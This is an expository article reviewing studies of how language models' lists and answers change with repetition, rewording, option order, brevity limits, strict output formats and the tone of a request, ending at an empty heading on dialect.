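The best-known figures on how lists change come from marketing. Several firms sell tools that claim to track where companies' brands stand in AI systems' answers. From November 2025, the market-research company SparkToro worked with one of these firms, Gumshoe.ai, to test whether the answers were stable enough to track. About 600 volunteers asked ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI search to recommend things such as chef's knives, headphones and cancer hospitals. They used 12 fixed prompts and ran them nearly 3,000 times in all.

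According to Search Engine Land's *AI recommendation lists repeat less than 1% of the time*, two answers to the same prompt had less than a 1 in 100 chance of naming the same items, and about a 1 in 1,000 chance of naming them in the same order. Some answers named two or three items and others ten or more.

However, exact matches can be rare even when the same brands appear often. If ten brands each appeared in 70% of answers, independently of one another, two answers would name exactly the same brands only 0.4% of the time. The study found that in some categories, certain names appeared in 60% to 90% of answers, although their positions varied.

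The items varied much more when there were more options to choose from. ECO (2026), a Portuguese business news site, reports 211 different recommendations in 99 answers from Google about science-fiction books. For Volvo dealers in Los Angeles, ChatGPT and Claude named only nine in 83 answers, but never in the same order. Fixed priorities could easily produce this variation in order. Under the Plackett–Luce model with weights from 9 down to 1, even the most likely order of nine items would appear only about once in 7,000 lists.

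The 12 fixed prompts measure repeat variation, not the effect of paraphrase. They don't measure it cleanly either, because the volunteers kept their usual settings, and differences between users are mixed in with differences between runs. Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query* reports that the researchers chose this deliberately, to capture variation in ordinary use. Their report has had no peer review. They conclude that positions mean little but that the share of answers naming a brand is worth tracking, which suits a partner that sells tracking tools. (Rand Fishkin, SparkToro's co-founder, disclosed the partnership and said he had expected such tracking to prove pointless.)

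A smaller part of the study comes closer to testing paraphrase. The researchers asked 142 people to write their own requests for headphones for a relative who travels. Almost no two requests looked alike, yet Bose, Sony, Sennheiser and Apple each appeared in 55% to 77% of the 994 answers. This suggests that the main brands keep appearing even when the request is heavily reworded. But we can't tell whether the rewording made them appear less often without knowing how often they appear under one fixed wording. The volunteers may also have added details that changed what they were asking for.

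### Rewording compared with repetition

To tell whether wording affects the lists a model gives, a researcher has to compare the average similarity between runs of the same wording with the average similarity between runs of different wordings.

Riasat (2026), in *When Stability Fails*, made a comparison of this kind with lists of 20 genes. She gave three models a table of statistics on 127 genes and asked for the 20 most likely to show a true difference between two types of tissue sample. Each model answered each wording ten times at temperature zero. Runs of the same wording were almost identical, but runs of different wordings sometimes had little in common:

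| Model | Jaccard overlap between wordings | Genes in common, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.00 | 20 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | 0.74 | 17 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.08 | 3 |

The two wordings differ in meaning, although the paper at first calls them semantically equivalent. Its appendix shows that under one, the model should weigh the size of each gene's difference together with the strength of the statistical evidence, while under the other, it should go mainly by size and use the evidence only to break ties. A model that follows these instructions should often return different lists, so Gemini's low figure may mean that it followed them well. How much the lists should differ depends on the table, and Riasat doesn't report how far the two correct lists overlap.

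Claude's perfect score is not clearly a good result either, because a model that makes little use of the table might well give the same list under both wordings. On another ranking prompt in the study, Claude returned 20 gene names per run that were not in the table.

Two of Riasat's prompts ask for nearly the same thing. Both tell the model to use size and evidence together, and one mainly adds that it must return exactly 20 different genes and no other text. The overlap between the lists from these two prompts would have measured sensitivity to wording much better, but the paper doesn't report it. The paper also compares only which genes the lists contain, not their order.

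A study of search ranking provides a larger but less direct test. In *An Investigation of Prompt Variations for Zero-shot LLM-based Rankers* (2024), Sun, Zhuang and colleagues used models with up to about 11 billion parameters to rank documents by their relevance to a query. They built 1,248 prompts from different instructions, output formats, role descriptions and arrangements of the parts. They scored the rankings with nDCG@10, which is higher when the most relevant documents are nearer the top of the first ten places. It runs from 0 to 1, but the figures here are multiplied by 100.

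Prompt wording could change which ranking method scored higher. On one set of queries, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 61.6 when it compared documents two at a time using a prompt from earlier research. Two earlier prompts that asked it to sort a whole list at once scored 60.9 and 53.8. With the best wording found for each method, sorting the whole list scored higher, at 66.2 to 63.4. However, the comparison favoured list sorting because Sun and colleagues tried 288 wordings of it and only 48 of the two-at-a-time method, and they chose the best wordings using the same queries for which they reported scores.

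These scores measure how well each list matches human judgments of relevance. Two lists can have the same score but different documents at the top, so the study doesn't show how much the lists changed.

A test of bare lists against lists in prose would need the same two averages, one from comparing runs within each format and one from comparing runs across formats. Prose is harder to score because a model doesn't always mention things in the order it ranks them. A reply may end with "but above all, memory", for example. The scorer has to record the ranking that the text expresses, or a difference in style will be counted as a change in ranking.

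### How the order of the input carries into the output

When a request lists options, their order may affect the model's answer. *Position bias* is a tendency to favour an option because of its position in the request.

In *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (2026), Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues tested this with Indian mutual funds. Each fund comes in two plans, Direct and Regular, which hold the same investments but charge different fees, so their returns differ. The researchers asked 11 current models for a fund's three-year return without saying which plan they meant. The models either received a table with one column for each plan or looked up the figures with tools. The researchers varied which plan came first.

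Most models gave both figures, each with its label. In 130 of these 145 answers, the plan that came first in the data also came first in the answer. When the researchers swapped the columns, the plan listed first in the answer switched with them in 61 of 84 matched pairs. If the models had ordered the plans at random each time, the answers would have followed the column order in both versions in only about 21 pairs, so random variation between runs can't explain the result.

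Neither order is a mistake, since the question didn't ask for a ranking. The researchers also didn't test whether readers act on the figure they see first. But a reader might take the first plan as the recommended one, when its position often reflects only the layout of a table. The layout also seemed to affect Grok 4.7's wording. The model called Regular "the standard plan" in eight of the ten answers that listed it first and in none that listed it second, though this was an unplanned finding from a few answers. Kimi K3 followed the column order only partly, because it also tended to put Direct first wherever that plan appeared in the table.

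*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence of how such an order arises in lists drawn from images. The researchers showed models of the Qwen3-VL family a strip of panels, each with a shape and a letter, and asked, for instance, for the letter inside every heart. The models listed the letters from left to right. Inside the model, the researchers found a record of how far along the strip the list had got. When they copied that record from one run into another, the model continued from the copied position in about 98% of cases. The order came from the positions of the panels and involved no judgment about the letters, so a model can produce an orderly list without ranking anything. Text tables may work differently.

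Position seems to matter much less when the options give the model a reason to choose between them. In *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026), Song, Zheng and colleagues put 1,700 hard multiple-choice questions to six current language models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Each model saw every question in eight orders: the original, its reverse and six random ones. The models also answered every question eight times in the original order, which shows how much their answers vary when the order stays the same. Many studies of position bias lack this baseline. Each option kept its label when it moved, so any effect came from its position alone.

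The models often gave different answers to identical requests. Over eight identical requests, GPT-6.1 Sol gave more than one answer to 18% of the questions, and GLM-5.3-Flash did so on 58%. Shuffling the options raised the share of questions with more than one answer by only 2.1 to 7.2 percentage points across the six models. For Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the share rose from 46.3% to 51.1%. A study without the repeated requests would have attributed all 51.1% to the order of the options.

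Not all AI systems show such a small rise. Song and colleagues also tested Jev, a commercial model that assigns probabilities directly to the options it receives instead of writing an answer. Jev repeated its choices more consistently than any of the six language models, but shuffling the options raised the share of questions on which its choice changed by about 26 percentage points. Consistency across repeats is therefore no evidence that a choice would stay the same in a new order.

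The questions in this test had correct answers and asked for a single choice, so the results don't carry over directly to ranked lists. They are consistent with the mutual-fund result, though. A model that can identify the correct answer has a basis for picking the same option wherever it appears in the list, but the fund data provides no basis for choosing which plan to mention first. An open request for preferences may be more like the fund case, particularly if the model doesn't strongly favor any option.

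### Circular rankings

Software can also build a list by asking the model which of two items is better, repeating this for other pairs and sorting the items by the results. Sorting assumes that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. If C beats A instead, the answers are circular and no ranked list can represent them all.

In *LLM-RankFusion*, Zeng, Tendolkar and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases among 100 text passages. Seven older models, from Flan-T5 to GPT-4, had compared the passages in pairs for relevance to a query. The researchers asked about each pair in both orders and recorded a tie if the model's choice changed when the passages swapped places. Each model produced on average between 10 and 105 true circles, in which it chose A over B, B over C and C over A with no ties. That is less than one in a thousand of the roughly 161,700 possible groups of three passages.

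Another pattern was far more common, with between 3,500 and 9,000 cases per model: A ties with B, and B ties with C, but A beats C. Zeng and colleagues count this as inconsistent, but many of these cases are compatible with a sensible ranking whose neighbours are close together. A tie here means only that position outweighed the difference between two passages, not that they were exactly equal. If A is slightly better than B, and B slightly better than C, position may decide both of those comparisons while A still clearly beats C.

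Ties can still make the final ranking depend on the order in which the items start. Bubblesort, one of the methods in the study, compares neighbours and swaps them if the lower one is better. Suppose A would beat C in a direct comparison, but B ties with both. If the items start in the order C, B, A, nothing moves and C stays at the top, because the software never compares A with C. If they start as A, B, C, nothing moves either, so the same judgments produce the opposite ranking, with A at the top.

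When sorting started from a reversed keyword ranking instead of the normal one, GPT-4's score with Bubblesort fell from 72.0 to 67.7 on the measure Sun and colleagues used. The score of Mixtral, a weaker model, fell from 65.1 to 39.9. With Heapsort, which compares items across the list, GPT-4 lost only 0.5 points and Mixtral 3.1. The final order therefore depended partly on the sorting method and the starting order, not only on what the models judged to be relevant.

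The direction of the bias also differed between models. Without worked examples, Mixtral strongly favoured the first passage, while Llama 3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B strongly favoured the second, so researchers can't correct for position by assuming that models always prefer the first passage.

### When list order is a ranking

A reader can treat the order of a list as a ranking if the request asked for one and said what to rank by. Many lists have no required order. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran's benchmark requires the first eight presidents of the US Senate to be listed in sequence, but allows the artists nominated for an award in any order. If the request doesn't specify an order, the model may list items by date, alphabetically or in the order the source used.

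The order of a model's list should also stay the same when someone repeats the request or rewords it without changing the criterion. If the request supplied the options, shuffling them shouldn't change the order of the list either, and averaging results over shuffled inputs can remove much of the effect of position. The same checks apply when a researcher infers a model's values from the order of its arguments.

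Some parts of a list may pass these checks while others fail. In the invented deployment example, memory and clearer instructions each came first in about half of the 20 further prose replies. Those replies support the claim that the model nearly always names one of these two first, but not a ranking between them, so a report of the results should show them as tied.

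## What is lost when an answer must be short

In the deployment example, the prose request asked for a few paragraphs of explanation, and the bare list left no room for any. A terse format removes some padding, but it can also cause three losses that are more serious.

*Lost content* is the caveats, reasons, minority views and links between points that the model would have included with more room. *Lost reasoning* is the working it would have written out before settling on an answer. Without this working, the model may give a different answer, not just a shorter one. *Lost objections* are replies that reject or qualify the question, such as "I'm not sure I would change anything".

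A model that gives the one-word reply "Memory" might have had more to say about memory, might have chosen something else if it had first compared the options in writing, or might have doubted that the question applied to it. The reply looks the same in each case, so researchers can tell these losses apart only by comparing it with replies in other formats.

### Counting the claims that survive

To measure lost content, a researcher can split a long reply into single claims, weight each by its importance, and check which ones the short reply still makes. If claim $i$ has weight $w_i$, and $s_i$ is 1 when the short reply states or clearly implies the claim and 0 otherwise, then

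$$\text{retention} = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

She should set the weights before she reads the short replies, or she may give low weights to whatever they leave out. The table applies this method to the deployment example, using made-up claims, weights and replies.

| Claim in the prose reply | Weight | One sentence ("Memory") | Bare list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory between conversations would be an improvement | 4 | kept | kept |
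| Memory is the most important change | 3 | kept | contradicted |
| Users must be able to delete what the model remembers | 3 | missing | missing |
| Without memory, users have to repeat themselves | 2 | missing | missing |
| Clearer instructions from the company would be an improvement | 3 | missing | kept |
| A way to end abusive conversations would be an improvement | 2 | missing | kept |
| Clearer instructions could also say when to end a conversation | 1 | missing | missing |
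| The model is unsure that it has any stake in its deployment | 2 | missing | missing |

The weights add up to 20. The one-sentence reply keeps claims with a total weight of 7, or 35%, and the bare list keeps claims with a total weight of 9, or 45%. The list also contradicts a claim with a weight of 3, because it puts clearer instructions first. She should count that separately from missing content, because it changes the answer. She should also count "faster tools" separately, because it appears only in the list.

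The model could have kept more within the one-sentence limit. "Memory between conversations, provided users can delete it" is also one sentence, and it would have raised retention to 50%. A low score can therefore reflect the model's choice of what to cut as well as the limit.

Measuring retention also requires a baseline, because a second prose reply would probably omit some of these claims too. If a second prose reply kept 70% of the first one's content on average and a bare list kept 45%, the format would account for 25 percentage points of the list's loss, not all 55.

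Greetings, repetition and closing offers of help get a weight of zero, so nothing is lost by cutting them. Deciding what belongs in that group is harder. In *ConCISE*, Ghafari, Kol and colleagues (2025) had a language model shorten each answer in three ways: summarizing it in new words, picking out its most relevant sentences, and deleting unnecessary words. A model then judged whether each version kept the core meaning and all the names, dates and places. An answer that shrinks a lot presumably contained a lot of padding. The resulting score matched people's judgments of which of two answers was more concise in 90% to 94% of cases, depending on the model that did the shortening.

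But GPT-4o wrote the wordy answers in that test, under instructions to add filler and repetition without new facts, so the method had only padding to find. In an ordinary answer, it might also treat the condition that users can delete their data as padding, since it has no name or date and a judge might not count it as core meaning. Ghafari and colleagues, who work at a bank, acknowledge that regulatory disclosures can look redundant and still be essential.

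### What a request for brevity removes

Poddar, Koley and colleagues (2025), in *Brevity is the soul of sustainability*, sorted the text of 500 answers to factual questions by hand. The core answer made up about 42% of the text. About a third was material that some readers would miss, consisting of additional helpful information (21%) and explanations (11.5%). The remaining quarter or so was padding, made up of irrelevant text (18%), conversational phrases (5%) and a little repetition. Much of the irrelevant text came from a few models, particularly Microsoft's Phi-3 family, so the share of irrelevant text could be quite different in current models.

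The researchers then added instructions to the questions. "Only provide the minimal answer" shortened replies by about 60% on average, and "Answer briefly" by about 38%. The shorter replies generally matched the reference answers better, which Poddar and colleagues take as a sign that quality didn't suffer. But the reference answers were also short. Their average length ranged from 4 to 68 tokens across the five sets of questions, so a reply that dropped a useful caveat would often have scored no worse.

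Their hand-sorted replies from one model, Gemma 2 9B, show more about what content was lost. With the minimal-answer instruction, the model gave almost nothing but the core answer. With "Answer briefly", it kept some explanations and additional information. When told to leave out conversational phrases, it sometimes left out explanations and additional information too.

A shorter reply also isn't always a cut-down version of a longer one. In response to a question about how to play music from an iPhone on an LG television, the minimal reply kept the condition that the television must support Apple's AirPlay 2. The reply to "Answer briefly" was longer but left out that condition, and it began with an instruction to switch on Miracast, a different wireless system. This is a single example, but retention would understate the change in such cases because it counts missing claims and not new ones.

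A length cap in the software could also cut off the core answer. In about 19% of the responses, that answer didn't come at the start, usually because the model opened with conversational phrases.

Poddar and colleagues left out opinion questions because it is hard to tell how short an adequate answer to one could be. Their categories also don't separate caveats from other additional information. Automating the sorting looks difficult, because when they had GPT-4o sort the text into the same categories, its agreement with the human annotators was only 0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement.

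### Questions that deserve an objection

Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025), in *Phare*, tested whether brevity makes models less likely to object. They turned satirical news stories into serious-sounding questions. One asked which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if a particular party won the elections. A model failed if it presented the invented story as fact. It passed if it replied that the event never happened or that it knew of no such event. (Some questions had a reasonable premise and only the satirical answer was false, so any other answer passed.)

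Each of 17 models received about 446 prompts that asked for a short answer, for instance "in a few words", and about 430 that did not. The brevity instructions significantly lowered resistance to the false stories, by up to 20%, in 11 of the models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B and all three Claude models. The other six, including GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.0 Flash, showed no significant effect.

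Three language models judged the answers by majority vote. Such judges tend to favour longer answers, so they might have marked short ones down unfairly. The researchers reviewed 50 judgments of answers given under brevity instructions and 50 of answers given without them, and found three errors in each group. Judge bias is therefore unlikely to explain the largest drops. But with samples this small, the true error rates could differ by as much as nine percentage points, so bias might have contributed to the smaller drops.

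Lack of room can't be the whole explanation, because "No such plan exists" is only four words. Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that an emphasis on brevity suppresses the nuance or justification a model needs to reject a false claim. A request for a few words may also imply that a short factual answer exists, making an objection less likely. Or the reasoning in a longer answer might reveal that the model has nothing to support the story, so that cutting the reasoning also removes the objection. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but a version that asked for a few words and added "or say if the question is mistaken" would help.

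### When short answers score higher

In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026), by contrast, brevity seems to help. Hakim started with 31 models and 1,485 problems from five benchmarks, and selected the 115 on which models with up to 10 billion parameters beat much larger ones. Seven models then answered these problems under three conditions. The table gives the instructions for multiple-choice questions, but the accuracy figures cover all five benchmarks.

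| Condition | Instruction | Four large models | Three small models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | none beyond the question and the word "Answer:" | 40.2% | 84.4% |
| Brief | give the letter and one sentence of explanation | 66.5% | 81.3% |
| Direct | give only the letter | 61.7% | 69.5% |

Hakim concludes that large models tend to write too much, that this leads them into errors, and that asking for brevity brings out abilities they already have. The way the problems were chosen makes this conclusion much less certain. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of getting each of 1,000 problems right, whatever the wording. Under one wording, it gets about 300 wrong. If a researcher retests only those 300 with a second wording, accuracy will rise from 0% to about 70%, although neither wording is better. Hakim averaged over several models, which weakens this effect but doesn't remove it.

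By the same logic, the small models should have done worse under a new wording, because they had done well on these problems before. But their accuracy fell by only 3.1 points in the brief condition, so selection may explain only part of the large models' gain. A fourth condition, with a neutral rewording that didn't mention length, would have shown how much of the gain was due to selection.

For multiple-choice questions, the brief prompts also told the model to give a letter, which the control prompts did not. The software marked a reply wrong if it couldn't find an answer in it. In a hand check of 200 random replies, the software had read 98.5% correctly. But the selected problems were only 7.7% of the total, so if the 1.5% of replies it misread were concentrated there, they could make up about a fifth of the replies to those problems.

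Results on one benchmark, BoolQ, support the suspicion that the clearer instruction mattered. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage, and its control prompt already told models to answer with only "Yes" or "No". The "brief" prompt allowed ten words and asked for a reason, so it invited a longer reply than the control. The small models' lead didn't shrink with the brief prompt, going from 23.5 points to 24.3. Hakim instead attributes this to the need to combine information from different parts of the passage.

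The reversal in the paper's title comes from two benchmarks, which contributed 13 mathematics and 11 science problems. The large models went from behind to ahead on both benchmarks. Hakim also chose the large models partly because they tended to write too much, and describes the overall two-thirds reduction in the gap as an upper bound.

The comparison between the brief and direct conditions is more reliable, since both prompts specify the form of the answer and neither was used to choose the problems. Removing the short explanation lowered the large models' scores by about 5 points and the small models' by about 12. This is evidence that the models lost reasoning, and it suggests that a sentence or two of working can be worth including even if several paragraphs are not.

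These results are compatible with those of Le Jeune and colleagues. Every problem in Hakim's study had a correct answer, so a model never needed to object.

### Strict output formats

Software that uses a model's answers often needs them in a fixed layout such as JSON. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), an early study of how this requirement affects accuracy, compared unrestricted answers with three approaches. The strictest, called JSON mode, forced the output to be valid JSON. The second only told the model in the prompt which format to use. The most relaxed let the model answer freely and then had it convert its answer to the required format.

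The strict formats tended to lower accuracy on tasks that need reasoning. When models answered freely and then converted their answers to the strict format, most were nearly as accurate as when they answered without restrictions. The final format was just as strict, but the models had already worked through the problem, which suggests that lost reasoning caused the drop in accuracy. Llama 3 8B did slightly worse after conversion because it made mistakes when converting its answers.

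Strict formats could help on classification tasks. JSON mode greatly improved Gemini 1.5 Flash's results on DDXPlus, a set of medical diagnosis questions. The researchers suggest that the format narrowed the possible answers, and that software made errors when extracting answers from free prose. Hua and colleagues identified the same scoring problem, so some free-prose answers may have contained the correct diagnosis but been marked wrong.

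Scoring can also make strict formats look worse than they are, as it did with Phi-4's JSON replies in Mehta's comparison. A drop in accuracy under a strict format is therefore evidence of lost reasoning only if the replies remained readable.

A strict format can also keep a model from objecting. Le Jeune and colleagues gave models *tools*, which are programs a model can run by filling in required fields, such as a location and a search radius. When a user's request left out one of the values, models tended to invent it instead of declining to run the tool. Leaving out a value lowered accuracy more than any other change the researchers made to the requests. The models could have asked the user for the missing value, but the tool's fields had no option for "not given".

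In a related test, the researchers added a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's request) telling models that they could refuse or ask, along with rules about dates and conversions. Some models then used the tools more accurately and others less accurately, and GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro did much worse. The test covered all requests, not just incomplete ones, so it doesn't show whether the permission to refuse or ask itself helped.

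### Explaining before choosing

Opinion questions have no answer key to show whether losing the reasoning made an answer worse, but researchers can test whether it changed the answer. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) did this with a survey about affordable housing. Models answered as American residents with a given political party and housing situation. They gave their level of support for a housing project and how they would vote on it, once for a site an eighth of a mile from home and once for a site two miles away.

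Three models answered 90 matched sets of prompts in three formats: a choice alone, a choice followed by a brief explanation, and a brief explanation followed by a choice. The table shows how often the choice in each of the two formats with explanations was the same as the choice given alone.

| Model | Choice, then explanation | Explanation, then choice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 96.4% | 79.4% | 17.0 points |
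| Phi-4 14B | 79.4% | 70.3% | 9.1 points |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 64.7% | 33.9 points |

The runs were separate and used a temperature of 0.7, so some answers would have differed by chance. Cai and colleagues didn't repeat the choice-only format, which would have measured this directly. The choice-first format is a rough substitute, since the model chooses before writing any explanation. By that comparison, chance probably accounts for most of Phi-4's 29.7% disagreement but hardly any of Gemma 3's, where explaining first changed about a third of the answers.

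Explaining first also lowered average support in two of the models, by 0.36 points on four-point scales in Gemma 3 and by 0.16 in Qwen 2.5. In Phi-4, 15.3% of answers became less supportive and 14.4% became more supportive, so the average barely moved. A study that reported only averages would have missed nearly all of these changes.

Answers given after an explanation aren't necessarily more considered than direct choices, because writing an explanation can steer a model towards whatever it happens to mention. All three models mentioned distance more often when the explanation came first, by 14 to 34 percentage points. That might have made a nearby project seem worse, although Cai and colleagues didn't test whether the explanations caused the changes. They conclude that the two formats are different measurement procedures, and that an explanation from one shouldn't be used to explain a choice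 made in the other.

In another part of the study, the researchers counted replies that fit none of the permitted options as missing. When they varied the questions that came before the housing survey, Mistral 7B completed only 171 of 720 sessions. It gave usable answers under all four versions in 29 of 180 matched sets, and in all 29 it was portraying a Democrat. Leaving out the unusable replies would have left only one of the survey's three political groups. Cai and colleagues don't report how many of these replies were objections and how many were badly formatted. This difference matters in a study of preferences because an objection may be the model's answer.

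### Models that reason privately

Models that reason before they reply should mostly keep the benefit of that reasoning, even when the visible answer must be a single word. The best evidence for this in the studies above is indirect. In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, models that answered freely and then converted their answers to the required format did about as well as models with no restriction, and reasoning privately before giving a short answer is a similar procedure.

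The other experiments don't show whether private reasoning lets a model escape this loss. Le Jeune and colleagues excluded reasoning models, which they expect to fail in different ways. The models in Hakim's three conditions and in the housing comparison didn't reason privately either. An instruction to be brief might also shorten the private reasoning, and the model would then escape only part of the loss. Poddar and colleagues found that this reasoning made up between 53% and 74% of the output in two DeepSeek models, but they didn't measure whether a request for brevity shortens it.

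Private reasoning doesn't show the reader what a short answer leaves out. If a model concludes that memory is desirable only when users can delete it, and then answers "Memory", the reader still doesn't see the condition. Private reasoning helps a model raise an objection only if the answer format allows one. A model that may answer only with a letter must pick one even if it has concluded that the question makes no sense.

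### Testing the bare list

The studies of Poddar, Hakim and Cai and their colleagues tested single answers, not ranked lists. None of them compared a bare list with prose or counted caveats separately, so their results say little about how much the bare list in the deployment example leaves out. Four versions of the request would separate the losses:

- Explain in prose.
- Explain in prose, then finish with a ranked list.
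- Give a ranked list only.
- Give a ranked list only, or say if the question doesn't apply.

After repeated runs of each version, the claims that appear in the prose but not in the bare lists show what content was lost. Comparing the bare lists with the lists that follow an explanation shows the effect of writing the explanation first. Comparing how often the model declines to give a list in the last version with how often it declines in the bare-list version measures lost objections.

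If explaining its answer changes a model's ranking only by giving it room to reason, a model that already reasons privately should give much the same ranking with or without an explanation. If the two rankings still differ greatly, the explanation is probably steering the model, and we have no more reason to treat the ranking that follows it as the model's real one than the ranking given alone.

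## Changes of tone, formality and dialect

The casual version of the deployment request ("hey, if you could change stuff about how they run you") makes the same request as the formal ones, but it also suggests something about the person asking. Slang, politeness, spelling and dialect can hint at a writer's age, education, mood or origin, and at the kind of reply they expect, whereas a stray space does not. Register is the hardest surface change to classify because a model that answers differently may be making a reasonable guess about the user or reacting to something irrelevant.

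### Justified and unjustified changes

Suppose two adults have the same symptoms. One writes, "I have a temperature of 39.5 °C and a stiff neck. Should I see a doctor today?" The other writes, "ugh temp is 39.5 and my neck is sooo stiff, do i need to see someone today??" A model might mention meningitis to the first and tell the second, in simpler words, that this can mean an infection around the brain. That change is justified because both people get the same information and advice. If the model sends the first to a doctor and tells the second to rest at home, the change is unjustified because a casual tone doesn't make the illness less dangerous.

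In harder cases, it helps to imagine that the user had stated what their tone suggests. Some medical advice would change if a user said they were a child, so childish phrasing can matter there too. But saying "I'm in a bad mood" wouldn't change the answer to a chemistry question, so rudeness shouldn't either.

Researchers can use the same idea in experiments by stating the user's age and background in every version of a request. The tone then adds little information about the user, so any remaining difference in facts, advice or ranking is hard to justify.

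### Politeness and rudeness

Multiple-choice tests are the simplest case, because the correct answer doesn't depend on the prompt's tone. *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2025) tested GPT-4o on 50 questions in five tones. The very polite prompts began with phrases such as "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" and the very rude ones with phrases such as "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" Accuracy rose steadily with rudeness, although earlier research had found that impolite prompts often did worse.

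In February 2026, the same researchers gave GPT-4o the same 50 questions again, for Dobariya and Kumar (2026), a longer paper also called *Mind Your Tone*. The steady rise had disappeared:

| Tone | 2025 paper | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Very polite | 80.8% | 82.2% |
| Polite | 81.4% | 81.8% |
| Neutral | 82.2% | 80.4% |
| Rude | 82.8% | 80.6% |
| Very rude | 84.8% | 82.6% |

Very polite prompts did significantly worse than neutral ones in the first experiment and significantly better in the second. Both results can be statistically significant because the researchers compared ten runs of the same 50 questions. That rules out variation between runs, but it doesn't show that a tone would help on other questions. The original gap of four points is a net difference of two questions out of 50. If a change of tone changed the results on just two questions at random, both would change in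 the same direction half the time. OpenAI may also have changed the model offered under the same name between the two experiments. Either way, the results don't support a general rule about rudeness.

The 2026 paper also tested four models on 570 MMLU questions, ten from each subject, and added flattery and threats. The table shows average accuracy over ten runs for five of the seven tones.

| Model | Neutral | Very polite | Very rude | Flattering | Threatening |
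|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3% | 81.0% | 81.2% | 80.8% | 79.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 82.4% | 80.3% | 78.0% | 78.1% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.4% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 89.8% | 90.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 70.9% | 72.6% | 67.0% | 60.5% | 64.2% |

Politeness changed each score by about two points at most. Threats and flattery sometimes changed scores much more, but in different directions. A threat lowered GPT-5-nano's accuracy by 11 points and raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 1.3.

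The losses in Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite are the best established. Its answers hardly varied between runs, so Dobariya and Kumar compared tones question by question, which accounts for the limited number of questions. Flattery, threats and extreme rudeness did significantly worse than the neutral tone, while the small gains from politeness could be due to chance.

They suggest that tone affects how much reasoning a model does before it answers, but they call this speculative. Some models may also have responded to a threat with a refusal or a comment instead of a letter, which would count as a wrong answer. The threats changed more than the tone, since "I will destroy you" adds a consequence that the neutral prompt doesn't mention.

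Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, used the same kind of polite and rude openings with 1,446 questions in six subjects. They tested GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout, and found that rudeness slightly lowered accuracy. In 36 comparisons between a very rude prompt and a milder one, accuracy was higher with the milder prompt in 27 and with the very rude one in five. The largest gap was 3.2 points, for Llama on philosophy questions.

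Cai, Shen and colleagues made 54 comparisons between tones. Only four were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about three if tone had no effect. When they pooled the subjects into sciences and humanities, every gap was below two points. Their results point in the opposite direction from the 2025 result from GPT-4o, but are based on nearly 30 times as many questions. None of the seven models in these experiments is among the strongest today. Each had to answer with a single letter, so the results don't show how tone affects longer answers.

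### Anxious and dramatic messages in medicine

In medicine, a change in advice can matter even when overall accuracy stays the same. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered patients' messages without changing the clinical facts. They used 61 GPT-4-generated summaries of cancer patients with questions, and 147 health questions from Reddit. A small Llama model rewrote each message to sound uncertain, like an anxious patient, or "colorful", like a dramatic one. Other versions contained typos, extra spaces or unusual capitals.

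Four models, including GPT-4 and one built for medicine, answered each version three times. The researchers recorded whether each answer told the patient to manage the problem at home, see a clinician, or get a test or other resource. They also resampled answers to the original messages and subtracted the changes that occurred without any rewriting. The table gives the remaining changes in advice about managing at home, in percentage points.

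| Change to the message | Advice changed | Changed to managing at home | Changed to managing at home, against clinicians' advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorful language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |

(The last column covers only the messages for which the researchers had clinicians' answers.)

Colorful language had the largest effect. Uncertain language changed more answers than extra spaces did, but it didn't lead to more patients being sent home than extra spaces did. Any disturbance of the text may therefore send as many patients home, regardless of tone.

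MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* describes an increase of 7 to 9 percent in suggestions to manage at home, but the paper's figures suggest a smaller increase. Across all nine alterations, advice changed by an average of 7.3 points, counting changes in both directions, and 4.6 of those points were changes towards managing at home. With colorful language, about half of the changes seem to have been towards more care. This helps explain why overall accuracy didn't fall, but wrongly telling a patient to stay at home may cause harm, which is more serious than the time wasted on an unnecessary appointment.

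Some of these changes might be justified. Uncertain language can alter the content of a message as well as its tone, since "I possibly have chest pain" is weaker evidence of chest pain than "I have chest pain". Changes in response to colorful language are harder to justify. Calling a pain "really" bad is, if anything, a reason for more care, but the models sometimes recommended less.

Human clinicians also react to tone, so Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *The MedPerturb Dataset*, gave similarly altered messages to 36 medical students and four models. Their rewriting instructions specified hedges such as "possibly" and intensifiers such as "really". They conclude that the models were more sensitive to style than the students were.

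This conclusion is uncertain because of how they measured stability. They used *mutual information*, which is high when the answer to the original message is a good guide to the answer to the altered one, but low whenever nearly all the answers are the same. A model that says "no" in 99 of 100 cases and never changes an answer scores 0.08 bits. A student who says "yes" in half the cases and changes one answer in five scores 0.28 bits, and so appears more stable. The models in the study almost never recommended managing at home, so the measure could easily have understated their stability on that question. A simple count of changed answers, compared with the count when the same request is repeated, would be easier to interpret.

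### Dialect

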